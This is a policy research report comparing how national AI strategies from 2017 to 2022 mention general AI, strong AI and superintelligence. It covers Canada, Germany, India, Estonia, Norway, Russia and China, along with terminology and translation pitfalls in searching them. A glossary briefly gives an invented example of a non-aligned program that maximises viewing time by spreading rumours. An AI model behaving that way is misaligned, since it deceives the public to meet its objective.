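# Mentions of general AI and existential risk in national AI strategies, 2017–2022

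## The national AI strategies of 2017 to 2022 and the terms to look for

A national AI strategy is a government document that is only about artificial intelligence (AI) and covers the whole country. Some have other titles, such as action plan, strategic programme or policy framework. Canada announced the first in March 2017, and by the end of 2022 governments in 68 countries had published one. Most of the text concerns research funding, training, industry and ethics. Some strategies also mention general AI, meaning a machine that could do most of the intellectual work a person can do, which nobody had built when the strategies came out. A few mention dangers that such a machine might bring, including that people could lose control of it.

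Those passages show what governments were willing to say publicly about the long-term dangers of AI in the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone counting them first has to decide which documents to include and which terms to look for.

### From one strategy to 68

On 22 March 2017 Canada's finance minister, Bill Morneau, tabled a federal budget that included C$125 million to launch a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, as the University of Toronto's *Federal budget 2017* (2017) reported the same day. The government chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which organises networks of researchers in Canada and abroad, to run the strategy. On 30 March Morneau promoted the plan at the launch of the Vector Institute, a new AI research centre in Toronto.

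By November 2018, Dutton (2018) could list 18 strategies in *Building an AI World*, a survey for CIFAR. He remarked that governments had never before released national plans for the same technology at almost the same time. The fullest count for the whole period comes from Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for a strategy from each of 205 states and noted the year and language of every document they found. They counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, when another 30 were writing one.

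Forty-nine countries published a strategy in the first four years, and the pace then slowed to nine or ten new countries a year. The busiest year was 2019, which accounts for 18 of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin could obtain and read in English, compared with three from 2017 and five from 2018. The totals are slightly uncertain because the paper's appendix lists 93 countries with a published strategy and 32 with one in progress, while its text gives 95 and 30. A difference of two countries does not change the overall pattern, but the figure of 68 is approximate.

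### What governments put in them, and why

A typical strategy is mostly a list of measures. Many list research first, including new laboratories, professorships and graduate places; South Korea, for instance, planned to train 5,000 specialists. Another large part covers skills, from AI courses in schools to retraining for people whose jobs may change. Strategies also include measures for industry, such as grants for start-ups and easier access to public data, and often a plan to use AI in government offices. Nearly every strategy also addresses ethics, usually through principles such as privacy, transparency and reliability. Faveri and Bhasin found support for research in 71 of the 74 strategies they studied and a commitment to ethical use in 68.

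Governments wrote these strategies mainly for economic reasons. Dutton opens his survey with an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add US$13 trillion to world output by 2030, and governments wanted a share of it. Canada's more specific concern was that its universities had trained many of the people behind the current methods and other countries were hiring them away. Its budget included money to pay researchers to stay, and in the Department of Finance Canada news release *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Morneau spoke of "good, well-paying middle-class jobs". Faveri and Bhasin also cite rivalry between states, since governments increasingly treated AI as a basis for economic power and influence abroad.

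In a 2023 study for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their students described national AI plans as often "performative", in that governments write them partly as declarations to the rest of the world. The intended readers include foreign investors and researchers. A ministry that wants to attract them has little reason to dwell on machines that might escape control, so officials may be concerned about that risk even if their strategy doesn't mention it.

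### Canada's strategy as a text to search

The primary text for Canada is a five-paragraph passage in the federal budget (Government of Canada, 2017), under the heading "Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence". The government praises speech recognition and self-driving cars, suggests that AI could help with economic growth and climate change, and argues that "activity needs to remain in Canada" if the country is to benefit. It then sets out the $125 million, names three centres of expertise (Montréal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton) and describes CIFAR's record in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. The passage does not mention general AI or any danger from AI.

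Higher Education Strategy Associates' *2017 Budget Commentary* (2017) noted that the programme's stated mandate "retains some ambiguity". CIFAR gave some more detail on its website. A September 2018 copy of its *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* runs to five printed pages and lists four goals, beginning with more researchers and graduates. The strategy comes closest to a concern with AI's consequences in another aim, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University's yearbook of AI statistics, summarises as making Canada a thought leader on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI.

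Canada launched a funded programme with a short description attached. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page that looks back on the programme, lists research chairs, three national institutes and training schemes for the first phase of 2017 to 2022. It also includes increasing understanding of the effects of advances in AI among CIFAR's tasks. The founding text is only five paragraphs long, so a search of it for general AI was unlikely to find anything. The absence of a mention there is much weaker evidence about a government's thinking than it would be in a fifty-page strategy, and a tally that counts each country equally hides this difference.

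### What counts as a strategy

Faveri and Bhasin require a document to be strictly about AI and to cover the entire country. This excludes digital strategies in which AI is one chapter among several, and plans for a single sector or department, such as Canada's later AI strategies for its civil service and armed forces. The document's title does not matter. Read literally, the rule would exclude the Canadian budget, which also covers immigration, tourism and stem cells, so Faveri and Bhasin cite the CIFAR web page as the strategy instead.

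Dutton defined a national AI strategy differently, as a set of coordinated government policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs. On this view a strategy is something a government does, and a website, a budget announcement or a task force report can all be evidence of it. Canada easily met this broad definition. The United States and Russia did not, because the policies had to be coordinated and Dutton judged that neither country had an overarching plan, though both governments were spending heavily on AI in 2018.

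Other researchers think that the United States came first. The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy, published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016, five months before the Canadian budget. Singh and Shehu start their history with this plan. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), a comparison of leading nations, also treats it as the American strategy, comparing its 50-page update of June 2019 with Singapore's 45-page strategy. Others might object that a plan for federally funded research covers only part of what a government does about AI.

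The United States is only one of 68 countries, but its case matters more than that suggests because its 2016 plan contains the kind of language that a search for long-term concerns is meant to find. The plan directs federal research past near-term capabilities and towards the long-term effects of AI on society. A survey that starts in 2017 leaves out this plan but can include the 2019 update, while one limited to strategies for the whole economy leaves out both.

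With so many definitions in use, the published totals disagree:

- For the end of 2020, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives Canada and "more than 30" other countries and regions, against the 49 countries of Faveri and Bhasin.
- The 2023 edition of the same yearbook puts the number published since 2017 at 62, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index*, where Faveri and Bhasin have 68 for the end of 2022.
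- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, had catalogued just over 50 by May 2023, as ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain* reports.

Even the list for 2017 is in dispute. The OECD has Canada, Finland and Japan, while Faveri and Bhasin have Canada, China and Finland.

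Definitions explain only part of this difference. The AI Index accepts any policy document whose stated objective is to support AI development while maximising its benefits for society, according to Our World in Data's *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)*. That rule looks more permissive than Faveri and Bhasin's, yet it produced the smaller number. The more likely cause is the search, since Faveri and Bhasin went through every state one by one and had until the end of 2025 to find documents that earlier compilers missed.

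The choice between these totals makes fairly little difference to a count of mentions. If ten strategies mentioned general AI, they would make up 15 per cent of 68, 16 per cent of 62 or 20 per cent of 50. The choice of documents for each country can distort the result more. France is the standard example. The mathematician and politician Cédric Villani wrote a long report that came out alongside the government's strategy in 2018 and supplied much of its content. A sentence about general AI in Villani's report is advice to the French government, and counting it as the government's own position would add a mention that no minister had signed.

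### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from AI research and philosophy, and officials use it loosely.

Narrow AI, which many strategies call weak AI, is a system built for particular tasks, such as translating text or finding tumours in scans. "Weak" refers to the limited range of tasks, not to how well the system does them, so a weak AI can beat every human at chess.

General AI is a system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. It is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or strong AI, and strategies use the three terms more or less as synonyms. In philosophy, however, "strong AI" is the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, a meaning John Searle introduced in 1980. A drafter who took the term from philosophy may therefore have meant consciousness rather than ability.

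Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every field.

A system is non-aligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or the public intend. Even a system with limited abilities can be non-aligned. For example, a program set to maximise viewing time is non-aligned in a small way if it learns to do so by spreading rumours.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

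Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also qualify, so the phrase may not refer to AI when it appears in a government document. Officials more often write about "long-term risk", a vaguer term for dangers from future, more capable AI. It can mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, depending on the author.

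People who worry about extinction from AI join these terms into one argument, in which researchers build general AI, it leads to superintelligence, the system turns out to be non-aligned, people lose control of it, and an existential catastrophe follows. A government can take up one step of this argument and ignore the rest. It might fund research towards general AI without mentioning alignment, or demand control over systems that are plainly narrow. A search therefore has to cover each term separately, and finding one does not show that the drafters accepted the whole argument.

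### Four kinds of passage

The term "general AI" can serve opposite purposes, so a simple count of its occurrences is not very useful. Readers need to distinguish four kinds of passage. The example sentences below are all invented.

In a *scoping mention*, the government names general AI to say that the strategy does not cover it. An invented example is "This plan concerns systems that solve defined problems, and it does not deal with general AI." Such sentences naturally belong near the front, where drafters define their subject. They show that the drafters knew the idea and expected readers to have it in mind, but they don't commit the government to anything.

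A *goal mention* presents general AI as something to research or build. An invented example is "By 2030 our universities will be among the world's leaders in research on artificial general intelligence." A sentence like this may have a budget behind it, which makes it the stronger commitment of the two. It shows that the government wants to pursue general AI, so counting it as concern about AI would get the government's attitude backwards.

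Strategies express concern openly only in a *risk mention*, which names general AI, superintelligence or long-term AI as a source of danger. An invented example is "The government will monitor the dangers that AI systems more capable than people could pose." The verb matters as much as the noun. "Will monitor" is a promise that a parliament can ask about later. A sentence beginning "Some experts fear" would only report an opinion, without promising any action.

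*Control wording* is a demand that AI stay controllable or under human oversight, with no reference to general AI. An invented example is "A human official must be able to overrule any AI system that a public agency uses." Such wording usually appears in the chapter on ethics. The example would apply to a program that calculates housing benefit, and the drafters may have been thinking only of ordinary systems like that. Control wording is easy to mistake for a worry about loss of control because the vocabulary is similar. Counting it as a risk mention would inflate the number of worried governments, probably by a lot, because ethical principles are so common in these documents.

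Some sentences are both risk mentions and scoping mentions, such as "General AI could one day escape human control, but it lies outside this strategy" (again invented). Others stay unclear even after a close reading. A promise to study "the long-term implications of AI" might refer to superintelligence or to pensions, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding paragraphs.

### Searching in the original language

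Most of the countries on the list do not govern in English, and language has already affected which strategies researchers include. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies because the text was not in English, and ten more because they could not get the document. *Good AI for Good* (2022), which compares the Nordic strategies with those of larger powers, omits China because it had no national strategy in English that covered more than one sector. Faveri and Bhasin include China, and they list no foreign language next to China, Germany or Russia, which implies that they used English versions of all three.

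A translation is usable for finding broad themes such as research or skills, but risky for finding a single technical term, because the translator has to choose among English names with different associations. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is the usual name for general AI, but 通用 means "for general use", so a translator could fairly write "general AI", "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". European Union law now uses "general-purpose AI" for models that can serve many different tasks, including those behind today's chatbots. An English reader could easily read that later meaning into a translated plan from 2017.

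It is safer to search the original for the local term, because a search for "AGI" could miss it. The German term is *starke KI*, "strong AI" (KI abbreviates *künstliche Intelligenz*). The Russian term is сильный искусственный интеллект, literally "strong artificial intelligence". Chinese has both 强人工智能, "strong AI", and 通用人工智能, "general AI".

German and Russian adjectives also change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a search for *starke KI* misses *starken KI* and *starker KI*. The Russian phrase for "the creation of strong AI" contains сильного искусственного интеллекта, which shares no complete word with the dictionary form. Anyone who searches only for the dictionary form will miss mentions and may wrongly conclude that a government did not mention strong AI.

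The opposite error, a false match, is at least as common. In English, "strong AI" turns up in "a strong AI industry", and the letters "agi" appear in "managing" and "imaging". The German phrase *starke KI-Forschung* contains *starke KI*, "strong AI", but means vigorous research on AI of any kind. The problem is worst in Chinese, which puts no spaces between words. The everyday verb 加强, "to strengthen", ends in the character for "strong", so 加强人工智能研究, "strengthen AI research", contains the exact string 强人工智能. Policy documents use 加强 often, so a machine search of a Chinese plan will return such phrases as hits for strong AI, and someone who reads Chinese has to check each one.

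## Strategies that define general AI and then leave it out

Between June 2018 and January 2020, official documents from Germany, India, Estonia and Norway each included a short passage separating narrow AI from general AI. Only Germany's is a clear scoping mention, meaning one that names general AI only to exclude it. Estonia's experts recommended leaving general AI out, but the strategy that the cabinet adopted two months later doesn't mention it. India's planners called general AI distant without formally excluding it, and Norway's ministry wrote that its definition of AI includes general AI.

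These four countries are a small share of the 68 with a strategy, and three are European, so they are weak evidence of how common such passages are. But they show how much the same distinction can vary in wording, purpose and official standing.

### What the passages contain

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) is the most formal of these texts. Three ministries, responsible for research, the economy and labour, drafted it, and the government adopted it on 15 November 2018, according to de.digital's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a government web page. In a box at the end of the foreword, the strategy acknowledges that no single definition of AI is generally accepted, then divides AI researchers into two groups. "Strong" AI means that systems "have the same intellectual capabilities as humans, or even exceed them". "Weak" AI solves specific problems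 with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government bases its strategy on the "weak" approach, which covers five fields: automated proofs, systems that model expert knowledge, pattern recognition (including machine learning), robotics, and interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2018. An early chapter, subtitled "A technical primer", draws two distinctions where the German strategy draws one. Weak AI only simulates thinking, like a chatbot that holds a conversation without any sense of who it is, while strong AI would think with "a conscious, subjective mind". Narrow AI handles one task or a fixed number of tasks, while general AI could handle a wide range of them. The example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM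 computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played tic-tac-toe. The chapter defines superintelligence as general and strong AI at the point where it surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". It concludes that, in the opinion of most experts, "we are a long way off the emergence of General AI".

Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), an expert group drawn from government, companies and universities, calls AI applications "kratts" in its report, after a creature from Estonian mythology. In defining the word, the group explains that narrow AI performs one specific task much as a person would, while strong AI could solve any task. The group first used "kratt" for fully automatic systems of both kinds. While working on the definition, it concluded that Estonia should "at first" concentrate on narrow AI, because "strong artificial intelligence solutions do not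 exist yet".

The last of the four, the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), begins with a definition of AI borrowed from the High-Level Expert Group that advised the European Commission, under which an AI system perceives its environment, interprets information and decides on the best action to reach a given goal. Under a subheading on "strong" and "weak" AI, the ministry writes that "we are still a long way from" AI that resembles human intelligence, which it equates with artificial general intelligence. It adds that parallel progress in many narrow areas does not necessarily bring general AI any closer. The passage nevertheless ends with the sentence "Our definition embraces both 'strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence."

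All four passages appear in the first fifteen pages, among the definitions and well away from any chapter on ethics. Their vocabulary differs enough that a simple search can miss them. A search for "AGI" finds only the Norwegian passage, and searches for "general AI" and "superintelligence" find only the Indian one. "Strong AI" misses two of the four, because the German translator put quotation marks around "strong" and the Estonian experts wrote "strong artificial intelligence" in full. All four passages use the word "strong", but not with the same meaning. In the Indian passage it refers to consciousness, as it does in philosophy. In the German passage it refers to ability, and the phrase "or even exceed them" makes superintelligence part of strong AI.

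### Reasons for setting general AI aside

The box in the German strategy defines strong AI and then leaves it out without giving a reason. Elsewhere in the foreword, the government promises to prioritize funding for AI applications in business, especially in small and medium-sized firms, which can't use a system that nobody has built. That probably explains the choice, but the strategy never makes the connection. Its research chapter says AI research moves so fast that it is "impossible to make reliable predictions" about its development over the next few years. It would have been hard to claim in the same document that strong AI was decades away, and the box makes no such claim.

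Estonia's experts gave the plainest reason, that strong AI did not exist. They were describing 2019 rather than making a forecast, and the words "at first" left them room to change their minds. Siim Sikkut, the senior official who chaired the group, went a little further in the foreword, writing that "we are still a way off from machines that can think for themselves".

India and Norway left general AI out on the grounds that it was far off. Neither gave a date or a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "a long way" means twenty years or two hundred. NITI Aayog appeals to "the weight of expert opinion" but names no expert or survey in that passage. Its strategy is much more precise about investment and growth, for which market researchers had supplied numbers. The same chapter forecasts that global investment in AI will reach US$57.6 billion in 2021 and that the world's stock of data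 will reach 163 zettabytes by 2025. Two chapters later, the strategy cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could raise India's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035.

Distance is a better reason to leave general AI out of a short strategy than a long one. Estonia's action plan covered 2019 to 2021, so even someone who expected general AI by 2030 could have accepted its omission. Germany's funding ran to 2025. Norway's ministry set no end date because it considered the field too changeable, and it promised to adjust the strategy "at appropriate intervals". This is defensible, since a government can add general AI when it comes closer, but the ministry didn't say what would count as closer or who would watch for it.

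None of the four passages calls general AI impossible or mere speculation. The Indian paper comes closest with "if it ever does", but that phrase refers to superintelligence. None of the strategies argues outright that policy has to deal with present systems first, although the Indian paper makes most of that argument a few pages after its definitions. It says that AI can do only the tasks for which it has been trained and is "still many years from achieving human like consciousness". It concludes that government should treat AI as an addition to an existing process, such as driving a car or sowing seeds, and not as a replacement for it, an approach it calls "AI + X".

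This argument relies on the wrong distinction. The drafters had defined strong AI by consciousness and general AI by the ability to do a wide range of tasks. Whether AI can replace a whole process depends on which tasks it can do and how well. A machine without consciousness could still overhaul farming if it could do enough of a farmer's work, so a planning ministry learns very little from knowing how far off conscious machines are. The observation that AI in 2018 handled only the tasks it was trained for would have been enough to support the conclusion.

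Norway's extra claim, that narrow AI doesn't necessarily lead to general AI, matters because any government that funds only narrow AI assumes it can develop one without the other. If better image recognition, translation and planning software did add up to general AI, Germany's public funding for weak AI would also have slowly advanced strong AI, even though the strategy left strong AI out. The Norwegian ministry is the only one of the four to address this point. Its word "necessarily" leaves open the possibility that narrow AI could lead to general AI, and the ministry offers no evidence either way.

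### Estonia's report and Estonia's strategy

The expert report was advisory, and the consulting firm EY prepared its text. Estonian World reported that the e-Estonia Council, the government committee that oversees digital policy, approved the action plan on 5 June. The cabinet then adopted *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of the Republic of Estonia, 2019) on 25 July. The ten-page document is mostly a table of actions with the responsible agency, deadline and budget for each, and the government promised at least €10 million to carry them out. The strategy does not define AI or mention narrow, strong or general AI.

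Estonia therefore has a scoping mention or none, depending on which document a researcher reads. The case resembles that of Villani's report in France, except that the Estonian cabinet explicitly says it prepared its strategy from the experts' proposals. The limit to narrow AI may also have survived in the word "kratt", which a search for general AI would not find. By June the government was using "kratt" as a synonym for narrow AI applications, according to Estonian World, and the cabinet's text refers to a planned "kratt-law" package.

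The effect is greater in the experts' legal chapter. They gave two reasons for advising against a single "kratt act" to govern AI in Estonia. The first is that kratts are human tools and will remain so "in the foreseeable future", even when people give them a good deal of freedom. The second is that "there are no known so-called super agents" that operate independently and have their own intentions, so the law can continue to address people. The experts also rejected legal personhood for AI because they thought it would give only an illusion of certainty and leave liability unresolved. They advised against a central register of autonomous systems too, calling it "unreasonable anticipatory regulation".

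The cabinet kept the conclusion of this argument but left out the premise that super agents do not exist. Item 4.1 of its strategy states that the legal system needs no fundamental changes, only amendments to particular laws, which the Ministry of Justice was to draft by June 2020. If such an agent were ever built, someone who had read only the cabinet's strategy would not know that part of the reasoning behind item 4.1 no longer held.

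The legal analysis relies only partly on this premise. Much of it concerns ordinary questions, such as who pays when an automated system causes damage, and the experts thought that existing Estonian law already covered most of them. They would probably have reached the same conclusion without mentioning super agents. The English version of their report is abridged, so the Estonian text may contain more on this point.

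### Dangers near the definitions and away from them

None of the four passages that define general AI mentions any danger, though the idea was familiar. In June 2018 the World Economic Forum commentary *India is a latecomer to AI* welcomed the Indian strategy and discussed Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. It explained that Hawking had meant AGI, while most current discussion was about "functional AI". The distinction served to reassure readers by assigning the frightening predictions to a technology that was not on the agenda. NITI Aayog drew the same distinction without mentioning the warnings. The only hint of unpredictable machines in its primer is praise for deep neural networks, which it says give AI "the ability to do the unexpected" that a mere program lacks. Its summary traces most ethical debate about AI to fairness, accountability and transparency.

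Searching the German strategy for the word "control" can be misleading. In the research chapter, the government wants critical hardware and software to be "under our control", which it explains as independence from outside suppliers. The strategy's goals also refer to people's control over their personal data. Neither use concerns a machine that people cannot stop. The goals also mention risks to public security, but these come from manipulation and misuse of AI systems.

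Sikkut came closer to the subject in his foreword to the Estonian report. He wanted Estonia to use AI responsibly, so that kratts "won't harm us if left unattended", as they do in the folk tales. He also reported that 67 per cent of Estonians expected the authorities to be rather careful with the technology. His wording concerns control, but the group defined a kratt as a narrow system. At the time, Estonian public agencies were using or testing 16 such systems, for jobs such as counting traffic and checking whether farmers had mown their meadows. None of them made decisions independently.

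The Norwegian ministry goes furthest. In the chapter on trustworthy AI, it describes autonomy as a challenge, because AI can make decisions and start actions without human involvement, and asks how to limit it. A footnote refers to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules for keeping robots obedient. The ministry also cites the World Economic Forum's 2017 report on global risks, which put AI among the emerging technologies with the greatest potential benefits and the greatest risks. The government adopts seven principles from the European expert group, including human control, with people involved in decisions, and technical robustness, so that systems "behave as intended". If developers cannot find an ethically acceptable compromise between the principles, development and use of the system "should not proceed in its current form".

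The Norwegian definition covers strong AI, so these principles formally apply to general AI, but nothing suggests that the ministry wrote them with general AI in mind. Its examples are training data, discrimination and decisions about individuals, and the measures at the end of the chapter mostly "encourage" companies and universities to follow the principles. A developer of general AI in Norway in 2020 would still have been subject to the government's stated rule about when to stop, whereas the German definition excluded such a developer from the strategy.

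### Whether officials considered general AI or copied a definition

These passages may reflect a decision by officials to leave general AI for later. Or someone who needed a paragraph on what AI is may have copied the familiar contrast between strong and weak AI from a textbook or a consultant's slides, without anyone deciding whether the strategy should cover general AI. A deliberate postponement should leave some trace in the document, such as a reason, a point at which to return to the question, or a consequence in a later chapter. Copied material would more likely come with stock examples and borrowed diagrams, and the rest of the document would read the same without it.

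Estonia's report has the clearest signs of postponing strong AI. The experts record that they changed the meaning of "kratt", explain why, add the words "at first", and use the absence of independent agents in their legal argument. They also asked the government to prepare a long-term AI strategy for 2021, which would have been a natural occasion to return to strong AI, although they did not list it as a topic. The decision to postpone was the experts' own, and the cabinet's text contains no sign of it.

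The German government did make a decision, since it states which approach its strategy follows, but the surrounding text looks borrowed from academia. The box divides researchers, not systems, into strong and weak camps, as an academic introducing the field would. The five fields resemble the subdivisions of a university department, down to the note that knowledge-based systems used to be called expert systems. The choice also doesn't have much effect on the research chapter, where the government declines to favour individual approaches and promises a broad-based system that can respond to the latest trends. The government planned to update the strategy at the beginning of 2020, but tied the update to the general state of the debate and not to progress towards strong AI. Officials most likely decided what the strategy was for and excluded general AI as obviously outside it, without examining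 general AI itself.

The Indian passage looks mostly copied. It appears in a primer, uses Deep Blue as its example, and illustrates narrow and general AI with a chart credited to Accenture, which the drafters acknowledge for helping to produce the report. They introduce the categories by saying "it may be useful to understand" them. The "AI + X" idea does draw a policy lesson from the limits of current AI, but the drafters present it as "an unrelated but interesting paradigm". The document's status further weakens the case that leaving out general AI was a considered decision. SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a page by an Indian digital-rights group, describes it as a discussion paper, and NITI Aayog's chief executive called it an "essential pre-read" for a strategy still to come.

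Norway is harder to judge. The ministry took both its definition and its diagram of the field from the European expert group. That definition is broad enough to cover any general AI, which would perceive its surroundings and act towards a goal, so the sentence that includes strong AI may just follow from it. In the next paragraph, the ministry considers whether the definition also covers simple rule-based software, which many Norwegian agencies use, and concludes that it covers some. The ministry seems to have been checking what the borrowed definition included. When the Norwegian government (2019) announced the work, it named ethics and personal data as the main challenges. The one sign of independent thought is the remark that narrow AI will not necessarily lead to general AI. The definition doesn't need that remark, so someone in the ministry, or someone who advised it, had an opinion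 on how general AI might or might not come about.

Consultation records could help settle these cases. The German and Norwegian governments both consulted widely before publishing and put material from the consultations online. If experts or citizens raised general AI there and the drafters answered them, the passages reflect a decision. If nobody raised it, copying is the more likely explanation.

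The table sets out the passages side by side. For Estonia it separates the experts' report from the strategy that the cabinet adopted.

| Country | Year | Term used | Reason given for leaving general AI out | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2018 | "Strong" AI | None | None in the passage; elsewhere, manipulation and misuse |
| India (discussion paper) | 2018 | Strong AI, general AI, superintelligence | A long way off, but no formal exclusion | None in the passage |
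| Estonia (expert report) | 2019 | Strong artificial intelligence | Does not exist yet | None in the passage; elsewhere, kratts that do harm when left unattended |
| Estonia (adopted strategy) | 2019 | None | Subject not raised | None |
| Norway | 2020 | Artificial general intelligence, strong AI | Not left out, though "a long way" off | None in the passage; elsewhere, systems that act without human involvement |

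## General AI and state control in the Russian and Chinese plans

Unlike Germany, India, Estonia and Norway, Russia and China included a goal mention in their plans, meaning a passage that presents general AI as something to research or build. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its plan in July 2017, and President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's strategy in October 2019. The Russian strategy adds that success could have bad consequences. The Chinese plan lists several dangers of AI without connecting any of them to general AI, and calls for AI to develop in a "controllable" way. That word can refer to people's control over a machine or to the government's control over a technology.

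The official standing of both texts is clear, unlike that of India's discussion paper. Putin's decree orders the government to report to him every year on the strategy and to fund it in each budget from 2020 to 2030. The State Council addressed its plan to every province and ministry and told them to carry it out.

### General AI in the Russian decree

Russia's AI strategy, attached to Putin's Decree No. 490, mentions general AI in three of its 59 numbered paragraphs. The original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), uses a phrase that literally means "universal (strong) artificial intelligence". The standard English version, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (translated for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, 2019), translates it as "artificial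 general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)".

Searching the original for "strong artificial intelligence" in Russian finds nothing, even with the right case endings, because a closing bracket separates the words for "strong" and "artificial" all three times. Searching for the Russian word for "universal" finds the passages.

Paragraph 5 defines AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and, in specific tasks, gets results "at least comparable" to a person's. An ordinary system can therefore already outperform people at its own task, and general AI differs in the range of tasks it can do. The paragraph also defines "prospective" techniques as those aimed at fundamentally new products, including general AI. Examples of these techniques include automatic machine learning, the automatic design of physical objects, and methods that learn from very little data.

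Paragraph 9 classifies the machine learning of 2019 as weak AI because it solves only highly specialised problems. A general AI, by contrast, could solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. Creating one is "a complex scientific and technical problem", and solving it would take natural science, engineering, social studies and the humanities. "Problem" here means an open research question, as in mathematics, rather than a warning.

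According to the next sentence, solving the problem may bring positive changes in key areas of life, but it may also lead to "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI. Paragraph 9 is therefore a risk mention, because it presents the creation of general AI as a possible source of harm. The German, Indian, Estonian and Norwegian texts have no such sentence beside their definitions.

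This is a weak mention of risk, though. The sentence begins with general AI but attributes the harm to changes that accompany all kinds of AI. It gives no example and doesn't mention a machine that pursues its own goals or that people cannot stop. The concern may have been mainly about jobs, since the first principle in paragraph 19 protects the right to work and promises people the chance to learn new skills. The sentence could also reflect a fear of losing control, but nothing in it particularly suggests one.

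### What Russia committed itself to

Under paragraph 30, basic research "must be aimed at" new scientific results, including the creation of general AI as the strategy defines it. The priorities for this research are algorithms that imitate biological decision-making, such as that of a bee swarm or an ant hill; systems that teach themselves and adapt to new tasks; and systems that break a difficult task into parts and solve it on their own. A general AI would need the abilities described in the last two priorities, so the instruction has some technical content.

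Paragraph 31 of the Russian strategy also calls for continuous state support to secure Russia's leadership in "prospective" techniques. It does not mention general AI, but paragraph 5 includes general AI among the purposes of those techniques. Someone who searches only for the term would therefore find the instruction to researchers but miss the promise of government support.

Neither paragraph gives a date or a measure of success. The decree's targets for 2024 were significant increases in cited articles, registered inventions and practical applications. Its targets for 2030 were Russian microprocessors on the world market and an end to the shortage of specialists. A government could meet all these targets without making progress towards general AI. The decree also sets no budget for general AI, and any state spending on it would have come from the general support for research.

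The decree does even less about the risk in paragraph 9. Paragraph 19 makes it a binding principle to prevent and minimise the "negative consequences" of using AI technologies, a phrase that also appears in the sentence on general AI. The decree defines AI technologies to include the techniques meant to produce general AI, so the principle formally covers them. However, the principle concerns the use of those techniques, while paragraph 9 concerns the result of creating general AI. Paragraph 57 also requires research to forecast how AI will develop and what social and ethical effects it will have, and requires decision-makers to take the results into account. Officials could have used that research to study the dangers of general AI, but the decree does not require them to.

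### The amendment of 2024

Putin amended the 2019 strategy with Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a notice from a technology-law tracking service, lists "strong artificial intelligence" and "large generative models", the kind of system behind ChatGPT, among several new definitions. The original 2019 text had no separate entry for strong AI, but it mentioned the term in its definition of prospective techniques and described the idea in paragraph 9.

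Some of these definitions may be revisions. DataGuidance also counts "dataset" as new, although the 2019 list already had an entry for it.

The amended strategy has the same name and 2030 end date as the original. Anyone who searches the current version for mentions up to 2022 could therefore mistake a definition added more than four years later for part of the 2019 text. A count for these years needs a copy saved before February 2024. This report uses the Russian text that the legal database ConsultantPlus saved on 12 December 2022, which has the original wording in all three paragraphs.

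### General AI in the Chinese plan

The State Council of China's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) contains 通用人工智能 (general AI) exactly once. The term appears in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The last of the five topics in the first area, on learning from big data, is "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory". The State Council does not define the term in the plan.

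English readers are likely to miss even this mention of general AI. The plan's best-known translation, *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), renders the topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Common" is a possible translation of 通用, but someone searching for general AI is unlikely to look for that word. The translation also changes "mathematical models" to "data models", which makes the topic sound as if it concerns databases.

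The Chinese plan never uses the term for strong AI, 强人工智能. A text search finds the string more than ten times, but in every case 强 is part of 加强 or 增强, verbs meaning "strengthen". One of these matches is in the heading of the section on cooperation between the military and civilian industry. The plan also does not contain the word for loss of control, 失控.

Counted by terms alone, China has one minor mention of general AI as a goal. The State Council set dated targets for much else. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. By 2030 it also expected major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but it did not list general AI among them.

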